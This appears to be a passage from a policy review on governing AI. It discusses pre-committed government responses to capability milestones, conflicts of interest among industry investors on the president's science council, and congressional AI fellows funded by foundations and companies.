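A government can also decide in advance how it will respond to a specific development. For example, it could require that if testers find a model can break into banks' systems without human help, the developer must give banks several weeks to repair their software before it releases the model. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule. The rule also makes it harder for an adviser to sway the decision at the last minute.

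Sarma and colleagues apply the idea to different kinds of policy. They want security measures to respond to models' demonstrated capabilities before release, rather than after a product is widely used. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses, but governments must prepare beforehand because passing the laws and setting up the programmes takes years. Biden's officials had done little of this preparation.

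The review also proposes events that should make a government rethink its plans, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard to observe because AI companies own the best data on it. METR had access to Anthropic's data in 2026 and still called its estimate of AI's contribution a guess.

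Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials find it difficult to define a threshold in advance and will argue about what it means when a model crosses it. This worry is reasonable, but a trigger that only starts a discussion gives advisers with a stake in the outcome another chance to stop the response.

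There is little evidence about how well such commitments work. Nitze's 1985 conditions for deploying missile defences were public and clear, but no weapon was developed far enough to be judged against them. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting threshold for large AI models on the first day of his second term. Several AI companies have adopted if-then rules for their own models, but they can rewrite those rules. A law would last longer, though Congress would first have to agree on a threshold.

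### What the law requires of advisers

American law handles conflicts of interest mainly by making officials step aside. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances or an outside employer's. The statute also covers special government employees, who are temporary officials expected to work no more than 130 days a year and may keep their outside jobs.

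The government can waive the ban in writing if it decides that the interest is too small to affect the person's work. It can also waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee if it decides that its need for the member's services outweighs the risk from the conflict. The rules for an adviser depend on their position.

| Adviser | Conflict-of-interest ban | Financial disclosure | Public meetings |
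|---|---|---|---|
| Senior full-time White House official | Yes, unless waived | Public | No |
| Temporary official | Yes, unless waived | Often confidential | Only as a member of an advisory committee |
| Committee member who officially represents an industry | No | Usually none | Yes |
| Friend who telephones the president | No | None | No |

The law is weakest for advisers who are friends of the decision-maker, and they may have the most influence. Disclosure shows that an interest exists, but readers must still work out whether it changed the advice. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rule on balanced membership.

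### Investors on the science council

Sacks and Kratsios chair the president's science council, and Trump named 13 other members in March 2026. Only one of the 13, the quantum physicist John Martinis, came from a university post. At least seven, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, run or helped to found companies that sell AI or AI hardware. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Friedberg, Sacks's podcast co-host, is also an investor. The council is now preparing the report on AI's risks that Clayton's task force requested.

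Critics think such advisers will recommend whatever makes them richer. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks, then a temporary official, had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He also has a political stake. Basu reports that he has given his blessing to a campaign of more than $100 million to support Trump's AI policies in the midterm elections and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

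Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that officials had told him to sell his stakes in some kinds of AI company but not others, and that the job had cost him money. The White House had given him waivers after he agreed to sell many of his holdings. The newspaper's count is broad, since many ordinary software companies now have some tie to AI.

His defenders can add that people who build and finance AI know things about it that outsiders don't. Biden's council also included senior people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker AMD, whose chief executive, Lisa Su, has served under both presidents. But most members of Biden's council were university scientists, who could question the executives.

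The argument from expertise is strongest for forecasts. Todd found that company leaders had predicted AI progress better than forecasters with no stake in it, while the academics who briefed JASON in 2016 left the group too sceptical. The argument is weaker for recommendations about regulation. Zuckerberg may be an excellent judge of what AI will do next year, but his company would have to comply with any compulsory testing the council recommended.

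### Fellows paid by donors

People who want lighter rules make a similar complaint about their opponents. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation had long worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as biased software, to licensing rules that suited the biggest companies.

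Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda. The foundation said it did not choose the fellows or decide where they worked. Outside groups have also long funded congressional fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such fellowships since 1973, and Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the association's AI fellows.

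Fellows usually have less influence than members of the president's council, because they work for elected politicians who can ignore their advice. Donors who fear a catastrophe do not usually profit when Congress passes a safety law. But conviction can also bias advice, as Weinberg's admission shows, and a foundation that selects people who share its worries can shape the advice they give without telling them what to say.

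Congress needs the fellows partly because few of its own staff understand AI. The Office of Technology Assessment consulted interested experts without depending on them. It hired outside specialists and invited representatives of affected groups to take part in its studies, but it answered to a bipartisan board. The GAO still offers Congress independent studies, but a member who wants someone in the office to explain an AI bill within a week may have to accept a fellow paid by a foundation or an AI company.
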